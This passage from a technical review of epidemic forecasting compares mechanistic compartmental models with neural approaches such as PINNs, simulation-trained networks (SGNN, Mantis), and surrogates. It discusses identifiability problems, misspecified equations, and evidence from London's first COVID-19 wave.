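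A correction is more useful for forecasting if it depends on the state of the epidemic rather than the date. For example, the modeller might train a network to estimate how much people reduce their contacts as cases rise. That relationship could still hold next month, but data from a single wave often aren't enough to identify it.

In the falling-growth example, daily cases rose from 403 to 1,000 while growth fell. The decline in growth might depend on the date, or people might be responding to the number of cases. The rule

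growth = 0.1 × √(1 − ln(cases/403))

contains no date, yet it reproduces the first 14 days exactly. The two explanations even agree until day 20, when cases reach about 1,094. If growth depends on cases, they then stay at that level. If growth keeps falling with the date, they drop to 326 by day 42. To distinguish the two, the modeller would need data from a decline or a second wave.

Learned corrections work better when the data cover the same conditions many times. Strey (2025), in *Scientific Machine Learning of Chaotic Systems Learns Reduced-Order Equations for Neural Populations*, recovered the correct missing terms in two chaotic test systems, even when the noise in one observed variable was five times as large as the signal. These systems keep returning to similar states, but a new epidemic does not. Strey also warns that even when a model fits perfectly, a different structure might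 explain the data too.

### Training on many simulated epidemics

A modeller can also use the equations to simulate training data instead of building them into the network. The review *The rise of scientific machine learning* distinguishes this approach from models that are part equations and part network. In *Simulation as Supervision*, Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues (2025) call their version a simulation-grounded neural network (SGNN). They argue that PINNs "can be brittle under model misspecification" because PINNs must satisfy one set of equations.

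To train an SGNN, a simulator picks a model structure and rates at random, simulates an epidemic, and distorts the results as a surveillance system would. The network receives the first part of the distorted series and learns to predict the rest. After millions of examples, its weights stay fixed, and it forecasts a real outbreak directly from past counts. SIR-INN also learns from simulations, but they all come from one model, and it must be calibrated to each outbreak.

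The training loss teaches the network to predict quantiles. For the 97.5% quantile, an observation above the forecast costs 39 times as much as an equally distant observation below it, so the network learns to set this quantile high enough that only 2.5% of simulated outcomes exceed it. With enough training, the forecasts approach

p(future | past) = Σ p(model | past) × p(future | past, model),

where the sum covers all the simulated models. Suppose 100 simulated outbreaks closely match a city's recent counts. Cases keep rising in 50 of them, fall after a lockdown in 30, and fall in the other 20 because susceptible people are running out. The forecast interval reflects all 100 outcomes, so it includes uncertainty about the mechanism, which SIR-INN's intervals leave out.

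Dudley and colleagues simulate SIR and SEIR models, with or without asymptomatic infections. Transmission rates range from 0.1 to 1 per day and infectious periods from 3 to 10 days. The transmission rate may change up to five times during a simulation, and a quarter of the simulations include interventions. The simulated health service detects between 5% and 40% of cases at the start, and this share rises to between 25% and 85%.

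They tested the network on forecasting weekly COVID-19 deaths one to four weeks ahead in the US states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico from April 2020 to November 2021. The table shows their skill scores converted to relative errors.

| Model | Relative error | Relative WIS | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGNN | 0.65 | 0.63 | 91% |
| Best model in the US Forecast Hub | 0.66 | 0.63 | 93% |
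| Median model in the US Forecast Hub | 0.87 | not given | not given |
| Chronos | about 0.97 | 0.88 | 82% |
| PINN with SEIR equations | 2.12 | 1.10 | 71% |

This is Dudley and colleagues' only comparison with a PINN on an infectious disease other than dengue, and it leaves unclear how badly the PINN did. Its error was 2.12 times that of the persistence baseline, but its WIS was only 1.10 times the baseline's. Wide intervals can lower a WIS, but the PINN's intervals missed 29% of the observations, and Dudley and colleagues do not explain the gap between the two scores. They also label the PINN as an EINN in the results for WIS and coverage. In the original tests by Rodríguez and colleagues, even a PINN without the additional signals had only about 1.03 times the persistence baseline's error for COVID-19 deaths. Those tests covered a different period, but a relative error of 2.12 suggests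 that the PINN was poorly implemented as well as based on the wrong equations.

The comparison with the Forecast Hub is impressive, but the teams there had to forecast during the pandemic. Dudley and colleagues designed their simulator years later, when the importance of asymptomatic spread, repeated waves and changing test rates was well known, so they had an advantage even though they used no COVID-19 data for training. They also used the original Chronos, not the stronger Chronos-2.

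An ablation gives better evidence that variety among the simulations matters. When Dudley and colleagues trained the network only on simple SEIR simulations, it produced overconfident forecasts of exponential growth. So moving a wrong equation from the loss into the training data does not by itself remove its bias. Dudley and colleagues attribute the failure to simulations that lacked both varied mechanisms and realistic reporting, so the ablation does not show how much each contributes.

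They also trained a network to estimate R0. On 5,000 simulated outbreaks from models not used in training, its mean percentage error was 18.6%, compared with 44.5% for a fitted SIR model and 35.7% for a method based on early growth. For New York City in early 2020, the network estimated an R0 of 6.14, close to later studies' estimates of above 5, while the growth method gave 2.35.

The estimates for other places are less convincing. The network estimated R0 at 6.11 in New York State but only 1.10 in neighbouring Connecticut, with a 95% interval of 1.03 to 1.21, although Connecticut also had a severe first wave. Its estimate for New Mexico was 0.75, which would mean the epidemic could not grow. Dudley and colleagues suggest that low values reflect successful containment or sparse data. Sparse data should widen the intervals, so intervals this narrow suggest that early testing differed from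 anything in the simulations.

The network has no compartments or rates that a modeller could inspect. As a partial substitute, Dudley and colleagues find the simulated outbreaks whose representations in the network are most similar to that of the real one. For COVID-19 deaths in Michigan, the 50 closest simulations had a median population of 10.1 million, almost exactly the state's actual population. They caution that the mechanisms in the retrieved simulations can be wrong for the real outbreak and depend heavily on what the simulator contains.

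### Mantis and CAPE

*Mantis* scales up the same method. Its training data cover more than 400 million simulated days from three simulators, which model infections that spread between people, through insects, and through contaminated water. The network can use up to 112 weeks of past data and, where available, related series such as hospital admissions.

In forecasts of early COVID-19 deaths, Mantis had a relative error of 0.65 and a relative WIS of 0.63, compared with 0.66 and 0.61 for the Forecast Hub's ensemble and 0.67 and 0.63 for UMass-MechBayes, a Bayesian compartmental model with a time-varying transmission rate. The Mantis forecasts were meant to use the data as they stood on each forecast date, which makes this comparison fairer than one based on revised data. The results also show that one compartmental model with a flexible transmission rate and good statistical treatment can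 nearly match a network trained on a vast range of simulations.

For the other diseases, the comparators were simpler models that the developers refitted at every forecast date. The table leaves out dengue.

| Data | Relative error: Mantis | Exponential smoothing | SARIMA | Relative WIS: Mantis | Exponential smoothing | SARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local influenza admissions | 0.85 | 1.15 | 1.10 | 0.86 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
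| Influenza-like illness | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.88 | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| Smallpox | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Scarlet fever | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.05 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| Hepatitis B | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Mantis beats persistence by 15 to 20% everywhere, while the smoothers often fail to beat it. This is good evidence that a forecaster can use Mantis without long local records, but weaker evidence for the mechanistic prior, because the table contains no strong general-purpose network. The developers tried Chronos and another pretrained model, TimePFN, but left them out because neither was competitive.

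In an ablation on COVID-19 deaths, replacing the network with one about 200 times smaller raised the error by 89%, so the simulations are useful only to a network large enough to learn from them. In a second, training the full network on real COVID-19 data alone raised the error by 262%. If that increase applies to the relative error of 0.65, the error becomes about 2.4, far worse than persistence. But a very large network trained on a few months of data was likely to overfit, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of mechanism. That would require training the same network on an equally large set of artificial series that don't simulate epidemics.

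They also report that Mantis had a lower relative error at eight weeks than any Forecast Hub model had at four, although the persistence baseline is usually easier to beat at eight weeks.

CAPE, the model in *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes*, loosens the mechanism further. It trains on real surveillance records of many diseases and represents each outbreak as a changing mixture of hidden population states. It learns these states from the data, with only light penalties to keep them epidemiologically meaningful. CAPE is therefore less vulnerable to simulator errors, but it can learn only from recorded epidemics.

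### Diseases outside the simulated range

Training on many models protects against an error in one of them, but not against one they all share. Dudley and colleagues acknowledge that such errors will carry over into the forecasts, and that they cannot predict which unfamiliar diseases their network will handle well.

A simulator can include a familiar mechanism but give it the wrong settings. In their simulator, an intervention starts only when daily new cases exceed a threshold between 0.1% and 1% of the population, which is 60,000 to 600,000 cases a day in a country of 60 million. Italy, which has about that many people, was reporting fewer than 2,000 new cases a day when it imposed its national lockdown in March 2020. The simulator's random changes in transmission can imitate an earlier lockdown, but the network does not learn from them that governments respond to rising cases at that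 stage. Mantis uses much lower thresholds, equivalent to 600 to 60,000 cases a day in a country that size.

The developers tested Mantis on hepatitis B, a disease unlike any in its training data. In the training simulations, everyone eventually stops being infectious, after at most ten days on average, whereas a hepatitis B infection can last for years. Mantis still matched SARIMA on WIS and had marginally lower absolute error than exponential smoothing. A recurrent network had the lowest absolute error, 0.82 times that of persistence.

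The developers caution that hepatitis B counts are stable and noisy, with few real outbreaks, so there is little to predict beyond a fluctuating level. Averaging away the noise is enough to forecast them well, which is why the smoothers nearly matched Mantis. The test shows that leaving a mechanism out of the simulations does no harm when the forecast hardly depends on it.

Measles would be a harder test. In Mantis's simulator, human-to-human diseases have a base transmission rate of 0.2 to 0.235 per day and an infectious period of at most ten days. So without seasonal variation or superspreading, R0 cannot exceed 2.35, while the usual estimates for measles are 12 to 18. A measles outbreak in an unvaccinated population could grow and end much faster than any outbreak in the network's training data.

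*Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) describes the same problem for networks that estimate a model's parameters. When the observed data lie at the extreme edge of what the simulator produces, the network has to extrapolate from its training examples. The paper proposes concentrating training on simulations that resemble the observations. This reduces the extrapolation, but if the simulator is wrong, the estimates still settle on pseudo-true values.

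A disease can also resemble the simulations at first and then diverge from them. Its early counts might look like those of hundreds of simulated influenza outbreaks, even though immunity to it lasts only a few weeks. The network would then give a confident forecast of a decline that never comes, and no one could detect the mistake from the early counts.

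## Whether case counts can show that the equations are wrong

Case counts from the first few weeks of an outbreak rarely show that the equations are wrong, because quite different models produce the same curve at that stage. Detecting the error that early would leave time to change the equations.

### The same growth from different equations

Suppose cases grow at a rate of r = 0.1 per day and people are infectious for 1/γ = 5 days on average. The SIR equations then give R0 = 1 + r/γ = 1.5. If people also spend 1/σ = 4 days infected but not yet infectious, the SEIR equations give R0 = (1 + r/σ)(1 + r/γ) = 1.4 × 1.5 = 2.1. The latent period delays each round of infection, so each person has to infect more people to produce the same growth.

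While nearly everyone is susceptible, both models predict cases proportional to e^(0.1t), and the modeller can match the number of cases by adjusting the starting number of infections. With constant rates, the share z of the population that eventually catches the disease satisfies z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z), which gives 58% for the SIR model and 82% for the SEIR model.

Knowing the average durations doesn't resolve the question either. Both models assume that people leave a compartment at a constant rate, so some are infectious for an hour and others for weeks. *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number* says this assumption is most likely wrong. The table shows what happens if every infection lasts the same length of time instead. All rows have the same growth rate and average durations, except that only some include a latent period.

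| Course of infection | R0 | Eventually infected |
|---|---|---|
| No latent period, infectious for exactly 5 days | 1.27 | 39% |
| No latent period, infectious for 5 days on average (SIR) | 1.50 | 58% |
| Latent for exactly 4 days, infectious for exactly 5 | 1.90 | 77% |
| Latent for 4 days on average, infectious for 5 (SEIR) | 2.10 | 82% |

Wearing, Rohani and Keeling (2005) prove in *Appropriate Models for the Management of Infectious Diseases* that ignoring the latent period always lowers the estimate of R0 for a given growth rate. They write in the abstract that the usual SEIR assumption about durations also always lowers the estimate, but their results show this only for fast growth. At a growth rate of 0.1 per day, the assumption raises the estimate, as the last two rows show.

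Wearing and colleagues also fitted models with and without a latent period to an influenza outbreak among 763 people at an English boarding school. The two best-fitting curves look alike, but R0 is 3.74 without a latent period and 35.9 with one. They attribute part of the gap to the small population. The estimate without a latent period was the same whether they used only the six points up to the peak or more of the data, whereas the other estimate changed a lot. Influenza does have a latent period, so the more stable estimate came from the less realistic model, and stability is therefore not a sign that the equations are correct.

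A wrong R0 doesn't always make the forecast wrong. Both school estimates imply that at least 97% of the pupils would eventually be infected. But they lead to very different vaccination targets, because the share of pupils who must be immune to prevent an outbreak is 1 − 1/R0, which is 73% for the lower estimate and 97% for the higher one.

A wrong constant can also make up for a missing compartment. An SIR model with an infectious period of 11 days has an R0 of 2.1 at the same growth rate, so it predicts the same final share of people infected as the SEIR model. The forecast goes wrong when the modeller uses the correct infectious period of five days, taken from the literature, in equations that lack the latent period.

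The two curves separate once enough people have been infected to slow the epidemic:

| Infected so far | Growth per day, SIR | Growth per day, SEIR |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.092 | 0.095 |
| 5% | 0.080 | 0.088 |
| 10% | 0.061 | 0.076 |

With 10% random noise in each count, two weeks of daily data give an average growth rate with a standard error of about 0.006. The difference is therefore too small to detect when 2% of the population has been infected, but fairly clear at 10%. This assumes the modeller knows how many people have been infected, which can't be determined from case counts alone.

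### What perfect counts could determine

A model is structurally identifiable if two different sets of constants can never produce the same continuous, noise-free observations. *A Tutorial on Structural Identifiability of Epidemic Models Using StructuralIdentifiability.jl* (Liyanage, Saucedo and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a first check before fitting. Practical identifiability concerns real data, which are noisy and limited. By one definition, a constant is practically identifiable if its estimate has a finite confidence interval. Both definitions assume the equations are correct, so a model with wrong equations can pass both tests.

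The SEIR model fails the first test when only the number of infectious people is observed. Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen (2026), in *Comprehensive identifiability analysis and reliable parameter estimation for an SEIR model*, show that swapping the latent and infectious periods leaves the infectious curve unchanged if the starting values of S and E are adjusted to match. They simulated an outbreak with σ = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, then fitted the same model from a million starting guesses. About 80% of the fits ended at the swapped values, σ = 0.1 and γ = 0.3.

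Limiting the initial susceptible share to 100% of the population would have prevented the mistake in this example, because the swap multiplies that share by σ/γ and so raises it from 70% to 210%. But the limit would not rule out the swap if the true rates were σ = 0.1 and γ = 0.3 and 90% of people were susceptible. The swapped version would then have 30% susceptible, which is possible for a disease that has circulated before.

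The effective reproduction number survives the swap. If y is the observed number of infectious people,

R_t = [y″ + (σ + γ)y′ + σγy] / (σγy),

which doesn't depend on which rate is which. During exponential growth y′ = ry and y″ = r²y, and the formula becomes (1 + r/σ)(1 + r/γ), the SEIR expression used above. Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen therefore call R_t identifiable even though R0 isn't. That holds only within the SEIR model. From the same curve, the SIR equations give 1 + r/γ.

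Under-reporting adds a second ambiguity. The reported counts stay the same if the share of infections that the health service detects and the transmission rate β both double while S, E and I halve. So a fully susceptible population with an R0 of 1.5 and 10% detection produces the same counts as a half-immune population with an R0 of 3 and 20% detection.

Neither ambiguity harms a forecast of the same series as long as the rates stay constant, because the matching curves agree at all future times. The harm comes when the modeller removes the ambiguity with a wrong assumption. Take the SIR model with growth of 0.1 per day in a city of one million:

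| Assumed detection | Assumed initial immunity | Total reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 58,000 |
| 20% | none | 117,000 |
| 20% | 30% | 82,000 |

All three versions fit the early counts equally well. Only the product of the detection share and the initially susceptible share affects the total, and that product cannot be estimated from early growth.

An unknown detection rate also makes it hard to tell SIR from SEIR. If the SEIR model with 24% detection is correct, a modeller who uses the SIR model and assumes 40% detection will infer that 6% of people have been infected when the true figure is 10%. Both models then have a growth rate of 0.076 per day. In the city of one million, the SEIR model predicts a final total of about 197,000 reported cases and the SIR model about 233,000. That difference is moderate, but the corresponding totals for infections are 822,000 and 583,000.

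Adding data on deaths can help. Liyanage and colleagues analysed an SEIR model that includes deaths from the disease. When the starting values are unknown, new cases alone determine only the rate of leaving the exposed compartment, whereas cases and deaths together determine every rate. Their analysis assumes that every case and death is counted, so it doesn't solve the reporting problem. *Practical identifiability and parameter estimation of compartmental epidemiological models* (2024) points out that only changing the model or observing a new quantity can resolve structural non-identifiability. Using more collocation points or training a PINN for longer would not resolve it.

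The timing of the data matters too. Saucedo, Laubmeier and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of Practical Identifiability Methods for an SEIR Model*, simulated outbreaks that peaked on day 25 or day 109 and cut some of the series off shortly before the peak. They made 10,000 versions of each dataset with up to 30% noise, and counted a rate as identifiable if its average error was no larger than the noise. Estimates improved when the data included the peak and when cases were counted more often. New cases per period gave the best estimates and cumulative counts the worst. The test was lenient, because they gave the fitting program the correct equations and starting values and began every search at the true rates.

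### When training is at fault

A PINN can fit case counts poorly even when the equations are correct, because it may fail to find curves that satisfy them. Comparing it with another estimation method on simulated data helps to distinguish this failure from an error in the equations.

Manifold-constrained Gaussian process inference (MAGI) fits the same differential equations without a neural network. It models the compartments' curves with a Gaussian process and requires their slopes to match the equations at a set of times. It then samples curves and constants that are compatible with both the equations and the data, which gives a range of uncertainty.

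MAGI estimates the constants and curves with less bias and variance than a PINN on sparse, noisy data simulated from SEIR equations. Both methods use the correct equations, so the PINN's extra error must come from estimation and training.

Xiao (2025), in *Comparing Manifold-Constrained Gaussian Processes and Physics-Inspired Neural Networks for Parameter Inference*, got more mixed results with an SIR model and an extension in which immunity wanes and new exposure boosts it. MAGI again recovered the curves more accurately, and the PINN tended to overfit when noise was high. But the PINN's estimates of the constants stayed stable as noise increased. Both methods had trouble estimating constants that have little influence on the observed data, and MAGI did badly on one of them. Combining the two methods gave worse results, because the network's slopes amplified the noise and MAGI then enforced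 the equations on those slopes.

As an easy first check, a modeller with real counts can fit the same equations with MAGI or an ordinary numerical solver. If the systematic errors disappear, the PINN's training probably caused them. If they remain, the most likely cause is the equations or the reporting model. A good fit from both the PINN and the other method would be only weak evidence that the equations are right, because wrong equations can easily fit early counts.

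### Residuals and formal tests

The most common check is to look at the residuals, the differences between the fitted curve and the counts. Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026) show in *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* that this check can badly mislead. They simulated outbreaks from an SIR model in a population of 100, with every case observed at ten points in time, and fitted five models to them. In one, the risk of infection is constant however many people are infectious, so the disease isn't contagious.

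They also developed a formal test that rejects a model if the observed series is less probable under that model than nearly all of the model's simulations. To estimate these probabilities, averaged over the plausible constants, they trained a neural network for each model on 2,000 simulated outbreaks.

| Fitted model | Rejected at the 5% level | Mean squared predictive error |
|---|---|---|
| SIR (correct) | 4% | 0.163 |
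| SIRS | 4% | 0.120 |
| SEIR | 35% | 0.912 |
| No recovery | 42% | 0.128 |
| Constant risk of infection | 42% | 0.085 |

The model without contagion had the smallest error on the data it was fitted to, and choosing a model by that error would have led to this one in 90% of trials. The formal test did better but still missed most of the wrong models. It could not detect the SIRS model, probably because slow waning of immunity hardly changes a short outbreak.

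The test rejected the SEIR equations together with the range of constants that Chatha and colleagues considered plausible. The equations themselves could have fitted the data, because an SEIR model with a very short latent period behaves like an SIR model. A forecaster who gets a rejection may therefore only need to widen the ranges of the constants.

Chatha and colleagues' real example is a 1971 influenza epidemic on the island of Tristan da Cunha. It infected 273 of 284 islanders in two waves, and 92 people fell ill twice. They fitted six models with different explanations for the second attacks, plus an ordinary SEIR model in which nobody can be infected twice. The average residual was close to zero for all seven. Even with the complete 59-day record, the formal test did not reject the ordinary SEIR model, although it cannot explain the second attacks.

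Comparing the models with one another worked better. Bayes factors, the ratios of the probabilities that two models assign to the data, gave strong evidence against the ordinary SEIR model and in favour of five rivals. The two best explanations were a mutation of the virus and a short window before immunity develops. An earlier analysis by Camacho and colleagues had also favoured the window but ranked mutation in the middle, so even data from a complete outbreak on a closed island did not establish which mechanism was responsible.

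The fitted constants also suggested that some of the equations were wrong. The estimated share of cases reported was close to 100%, with little uncertainty, in the ordinary SEIR model and the other model that fit badly, but very uncertain in the rest. A constant at the limit of its allowed range, or an absurd one such as the 77-day latent period in the American COVID-19 fit, is a reason to doubt the equations. This can give an early warning, but only for constants whose true values are roughly known.

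### Drift in the constants and rolling tests

If the equations were right, refitting them each week would give roughly the same constants. In the falling-growth example, the fitted rate drops from 0.0825 in the first week to 0.0475 in the second. With 10% noise in the daily counts, this drop is about 1.4 times its standard error, so on day 14 it could easily be due to chance.

Testing all the daily counts for a bend in their logarithms is more efficient. The estimated bend is typically 1.6 times its standard error on day 14, 2.2 times on day 16 and 3.7 times on day 20, when cases peak. Drift can therefore give a warning before the turning point, though only by a few days in this example. Weekend reporting or a backlog of tests would delay the warning.

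Rolling out-of-sample tests repeatedly fit the model to the data available up to a given date and score its forecast of what followed. They can reveal errors that don't show up in the residuals, but they are slow, because a four-week forecast can't be scored until four weeks have passed. In the same example, the 28% overshoot on day 14 is also hard to distinguish from noise, which alone would throw off a forecast made on day 7 by nearly 20%. Rolling tests also can't distinguish the SIR and SEIR models during early growth, when both predict the same exponential growth.

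Case counts are much more useful for showing that the equations are wrong when the modeller can pool many regions or past seasons, because earlier waves include turning points. A health department can test an influenza model this way before the current season peaks. During the first wave of a new disease, no such record exists.

Even a clear drift doesn't show what caused it. In the falling-growth example, growth slows because people are reducing their contacts, but in a city of one million, an SIR model with constant rates can produce nearly the same counts because susceptible people run short. With an infectious period of five days, an R0 of 1.65 and 5.3% of infections detected, the model stays within about 2% of the true curve throughout the first 14 days. It then forecasts about 690 cases on day 28, when the true number is 932. Constant growth, the other wrong equation, forecasts 2,484.

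Refitting with rival structures is useful here even though the case counts can't show which structure is better. On day 14, six days before the peak, the gap between 690 and 2,484 shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of equations. The method covers only the structures the modeller thinks to try, and in this case neither of the two is right.

Comparing the rival explanations also shows which new data would be worth collecting. The SIR explanation implies that about a quarter of the city has been infected by day 14. If the health service instead detects 25% of infections, the share is nearer 6%. *Anchoring the mean generation time in the SEIR to mitigate biases* mentions antibody surveys as a way to measure the share infected by the end of an epidemic, and they can also be used during one. Antibodies take a week or more to appear, so the results would lag somewhat, but a random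 sample of 500 people could distinguish a quarter from 6%.

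## How much accuracy is lost on human-to-human diseases

Measuring how much accuracy is lost when the equations are wrong requires running the same model on an epidemic that follows its equations and on one that does not. Rama and colleagues came close to this in their 2026 comparison. They used two models to forecast simulated epidemics generated by the models' own equations, and then London's first COVID-19 wave, when a lockdown missing from the equations changed transmission.

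One model is the surrogate network with 16 age groups. The other is a stochastic model with the same compartments, in which the number of people who move on each day varies randomly. To calibrate the stochastic model, Rama and colleagues simulated epidemics with many combinations of constants and kept those closest to the observed counts. They repeated this ten times with a stricter limit each time, which left 1,000 combinations. They recalibrated both models every week and forecast one to four weeks ahead.

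| Test | Surrogate: relative error | Stochastic: relative error | Surrogate: coverage of 90% intervals | Stochastic: coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, R0 = 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 55% | 100% |
| Simulated, R0 = 2 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 32% | 100% |
| Simulated, R0 = 1.5, more noise | 0.33 | 0.30 | 59% | 94% |
| Simulated, R0 = 2, more noise | 0.22 | 0.19 | 52% | 96% |
| London, COVID-19 deaths | 2.53 | 3.58 | 39% | 44% |

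### Simulated epidemics that match the equations

With the right equations, the surrogate and the stochastic model both cut the persistence baseline's error by at least two thirds, even with the noisier data. The surrogate's error was 20% higher than the stochastic model's for R0 = 1.5 and 35% higher for R0 = 2, but only about 10% higher in the noisier versions. Near the peak, the surrogate's median forecasts missed the observed count by up to 15% and 18% in the two main tests, compared with up to 4% and 14% for the stochastic model.

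The surrogate estimated R0 at least as accurately as the stochastic model. When Rama and colleagues gave both models the complete series, the surrogate's estimates were off by 0.1% and 1.1%, and the stochastic model's by 1.0% and 2.0%.

The simulated tests also gave the stochastic model a slight advantage. Each simulated epidemic began with 1,000 infected people, whom Rama and colleagues divided between age groups and compartments by the same rule that the stochastic model uses. They had trained the surrogate on epidemics that start with one infectious person in each age group, and it can only shift those epidemic curves in time. Some of its extra error may come from this difference in starting conditions, so the gap may not be due entirely to replacing the solver with a network.

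### London's first COVID-19 wave

*Quantifying the impact of physical distance measures on the transmission of COVID-19* surveyed UK adults starting the day after the lockdown of 23 March 2020. Participants reported an average of 2.8 contacts a day, compared with 10.8 in normal times. The paper estimated that this drop would reduce the reproduction number from 2.6 to 0.62.

With the latent and infectious periods that Rama and colleagues assume, infections double every three and a half days at a reproduction number of 2.6 and halve about every ten days at 0.62. A model that projected the pre-lockdown growth rate would overestimate new infections about 40-fold two weeks after the lockdown. Deaths respond later and more gradually, and weekly recalibration can correct some of the error, so the forecasts of deaths had smaller errors.

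The forecasts were still much worse than repeating the last count. The first ones, from mid-March, were too low. After that, both models overestimated deaths throughout the rise and around the peak, by a factor of about two one week ahead and four to seven three and four weeks ahead. The observed deaths fell below even the 90% intervals. These intervals were fairly wide in this phase, so their coverage was low mainly because they were too high.

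The next table shows the relative error by horizon. The last two columns come from a second run, in which Rama and colleagues calibrated the models only to the latest five weeks and weighted those weeks equally.

| Horizon | Surrogate, all past weeks | Stochastic, all past weeks | Surrogate, last 5 weeks | Stochastic, last 5 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2.12 | 2.03 | 1.77 | 1.87 |
| 2 weeks | 2.21 | 2.88 | 1.86 | 2.85 |
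| 3 weeks | 2.64 | 4.03 | 2.39 | 4.00 |
| 4 weeks | 2.85 | 4.34 | 2.65 | 4.24 |
| All horizons | 2.53 | 3.58 | 2.26 | 3.51 |

The relative error generally fell at longer forecast horizons in the simulations but rose in London. In London, the equations therefore reduced accuracy most at three and four weeks ahead, when modeling how the disease spreads should be most useful.

The surrogate did better with the shorter window. Its 90% intervals contained 62% of the observations, up from 39%, and its 50% intervals contained 38%, up from 8%. The stochastic model's error hardly changed, and the coverage of its 90% intervals fell from 44% to 36%. Relying less on the growth before the lockdown probably helped the surrogate, but Rama and colleagues changed the window and the weighting together, so their separate effects are unknown. The surrogate's error was still more than twice the baseline's.

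### Why recalibration could not rescue the forecasts

Both models captured the epidemic's slowdown, but represented it as the result of a shortage of susceptible people. On 29 March, six days after the lockdown, the stochastic model's median estimate of R_t was below 1. Since R0 could not go below 1.3, this implies that at least 23% of Londoners had already caught the disease.

By the final week, 19 July, the surrogate's estimates of R0 (1.64) and R_t (0.74) were close to the stochastic model's (1.63 and 0.73). Both pairs imply that about 55% of the city had been infected, but antibody surveys that spring and summer put the share below 20%.

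Lower values of R0 would not have solved the problem. Even with R0 = 1.3, a well-mixed SEIR epidemic eventually infects 42% of the population. Age structure lowers that figure somewhat, but probably not to London's level. Rama and colleagues also took the risk of death at each age from the literature and kept it fixed, so models that overestimated infections also overestimated deaths. The models could match the early rise in deaths, but not a peak as low as the real one.

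### Why the surrogate did better than the stochastic model

The surrogate was less accurate than the stochastic model in the simulations but more accurate in London. Rama and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation that the neural network has some flexibility to follow curves that depart from the equations. This seems unlikely to explain much of the difference, because they trained the network to reproduce solutions of the equations and then froze its weights.

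The two models also treat the registration of deaths differently. In the stochastic model, every death is registered after the same number of days. In the surrogate's equations, the wait varies, and a constant fraction of unregistered deaths is registered each day. If the average wait is 21 days, the number of deaths registered per week can fall by at most 28% from one week to the next, even if people stop dying. A variable wait also makes the peak in registered deaths lower and broader.

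This matches the errors in London. The surrogate predicted fewer deaths than the stochastic model during the rise and around the peak, which brought it closer to the truth. After the peak, it predicted too slow a decline, and the stochastic model was closer. The simulated tests could not reveal the difference because they used infection counts, which do not depend on how long registration takes.

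The fitting methods also differ. Fitting the surrogate assumes Poisson noise and holds the initial number of infections fixed, while fitting the stochastic model minimises a percentage error on a logarithmic scale and estimates that number. The models' ranking in London is therefore weak evidence that neural networks cope better with wrong equations. Rama and colleagues likewise describe their study as a comparison of two specific implementations.

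### How much of the London error comes from missing behaviour

The surrogate's relative error was 11 to 20 times as large in London as in the two main simulations, and the stochastic model's was 19 to 38 times as large. The lockdown alone does not explain these increases. People also changed their behaviour voluntarily, and the restrictions changed during the study period. According to *Social mixing patterns in the UK*, many shops, restaurants and pubs had reopened by July. The London data were deaths instead of infections, so the models also had to estimate a reporting delay. Deaths may also have been recorded less completely at some times than at others.

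Rama and colleagues kept the setting minimal so they could compare the two methods without extra data. They did not run a version with interventions, which would have shown how much of the error came from leaving them out. The results also come from a single wave, with 15 to 18 overlapping forecasts at each horizon.

An earlier study, *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025), provides an approximate version of the missing comparison. It forecasts first-wave deaths in London and eight other places, using a similar age-structured SEIR model with delayed deaths. Rama and colleagues took their persistence baseline from this study. The main difference is that all three of its models allow behaviour to affect transmission.

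The first model uses Google's mobility data. If mobility is down by half, the model multiplies the infection rate by 0.5², or 0.25, because both people in a contact have to be out. For forecasts, it holds mobility at its latest value. The second model adds a compartment of cautious susceptible people, who are less likely to catch the disease. More people become cautious as reported deaths rise, and they relax again later. The third model has no such compartment and lowers the infection rate as recent and cumulative deaths rise.

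In London, all three models had a significantly better WIS than the persistence baseline, so compartmental equations can usefully forecast this wave when they include some account of behaviour. Their estimates of London's R0 were 2.54, 2.77 and 2.38, much higher than the 1.64 that Rama and colleagues obtained without modelling behaviour. The estimates can be higher because caution can account for the slowdown in these models, without a low R0 and widespread immunity.

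The comparison isn't exact. Gozzi and colleagues used ten age groups instead of 16, included a seasonal effect, and gave their models more constants to fit. They also judged performance by the typical ratio to the baseline across forecast dates, whereas Rama and colleagues divided the model's average error by the baseline's, and a few very bad forecasts near the peak can dominate those averages. These differences could account for part of the gap, but they seem unlikely to turn an error 2.5 times the baseline's into one clearly below it.

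The benefit of adding behaviour varied by place. Across all nine places, the median WIS relative to the baseline was 0.64 for the model with cautious people, 0.67 for the mobility model and 0.83 for the third. But the mobility model did significantly worse than the baseline in Bogotá, as did the third model in Rio de Janeiro. Mobility in Bogotá had fallen early in 2020 in response to the global emergency, while cases and deaths kept rising. The model with cautious people needs no mobility data, but Gozzi and colleagues warn that such models can wrongly attribute the effects of reporting errors or a new variant to a change in behaviour.

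Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Neglecting Changes in Behavior*, examined the same omission in 30 US locations. They fitted first-wave deaths with a constant-transmission model and with three models in which deaths reduce transmission. They conclude that standard models misestimate both how transmissible a disease is and how many people it will eventually infect.

### When only infections are observed

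The London case shows what happens when a surrogate has the wrong equations. Su and colleagues tested other ways of combining networks with epidemic models, including jointly fitted networks, and began by listing failures. They illustrated these with plotted forecasts, which show that the failures happen but not how often.

The first experiments used neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs), in which a network learns how fast a hidden state changes and a numerical solver computes the resulting curve. A neural ODE trained on the first fifth of a simulated SIR epidemic predicted the rest well when it was given all three compartments. Given only the infectious share I(t), it still fitted the training data, but its estimates of the other compartments drifted from the true values and ruined the later forecast. Training the network both forwards and backwards in time did not solve this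 because it added no information about the unobserved compartments.

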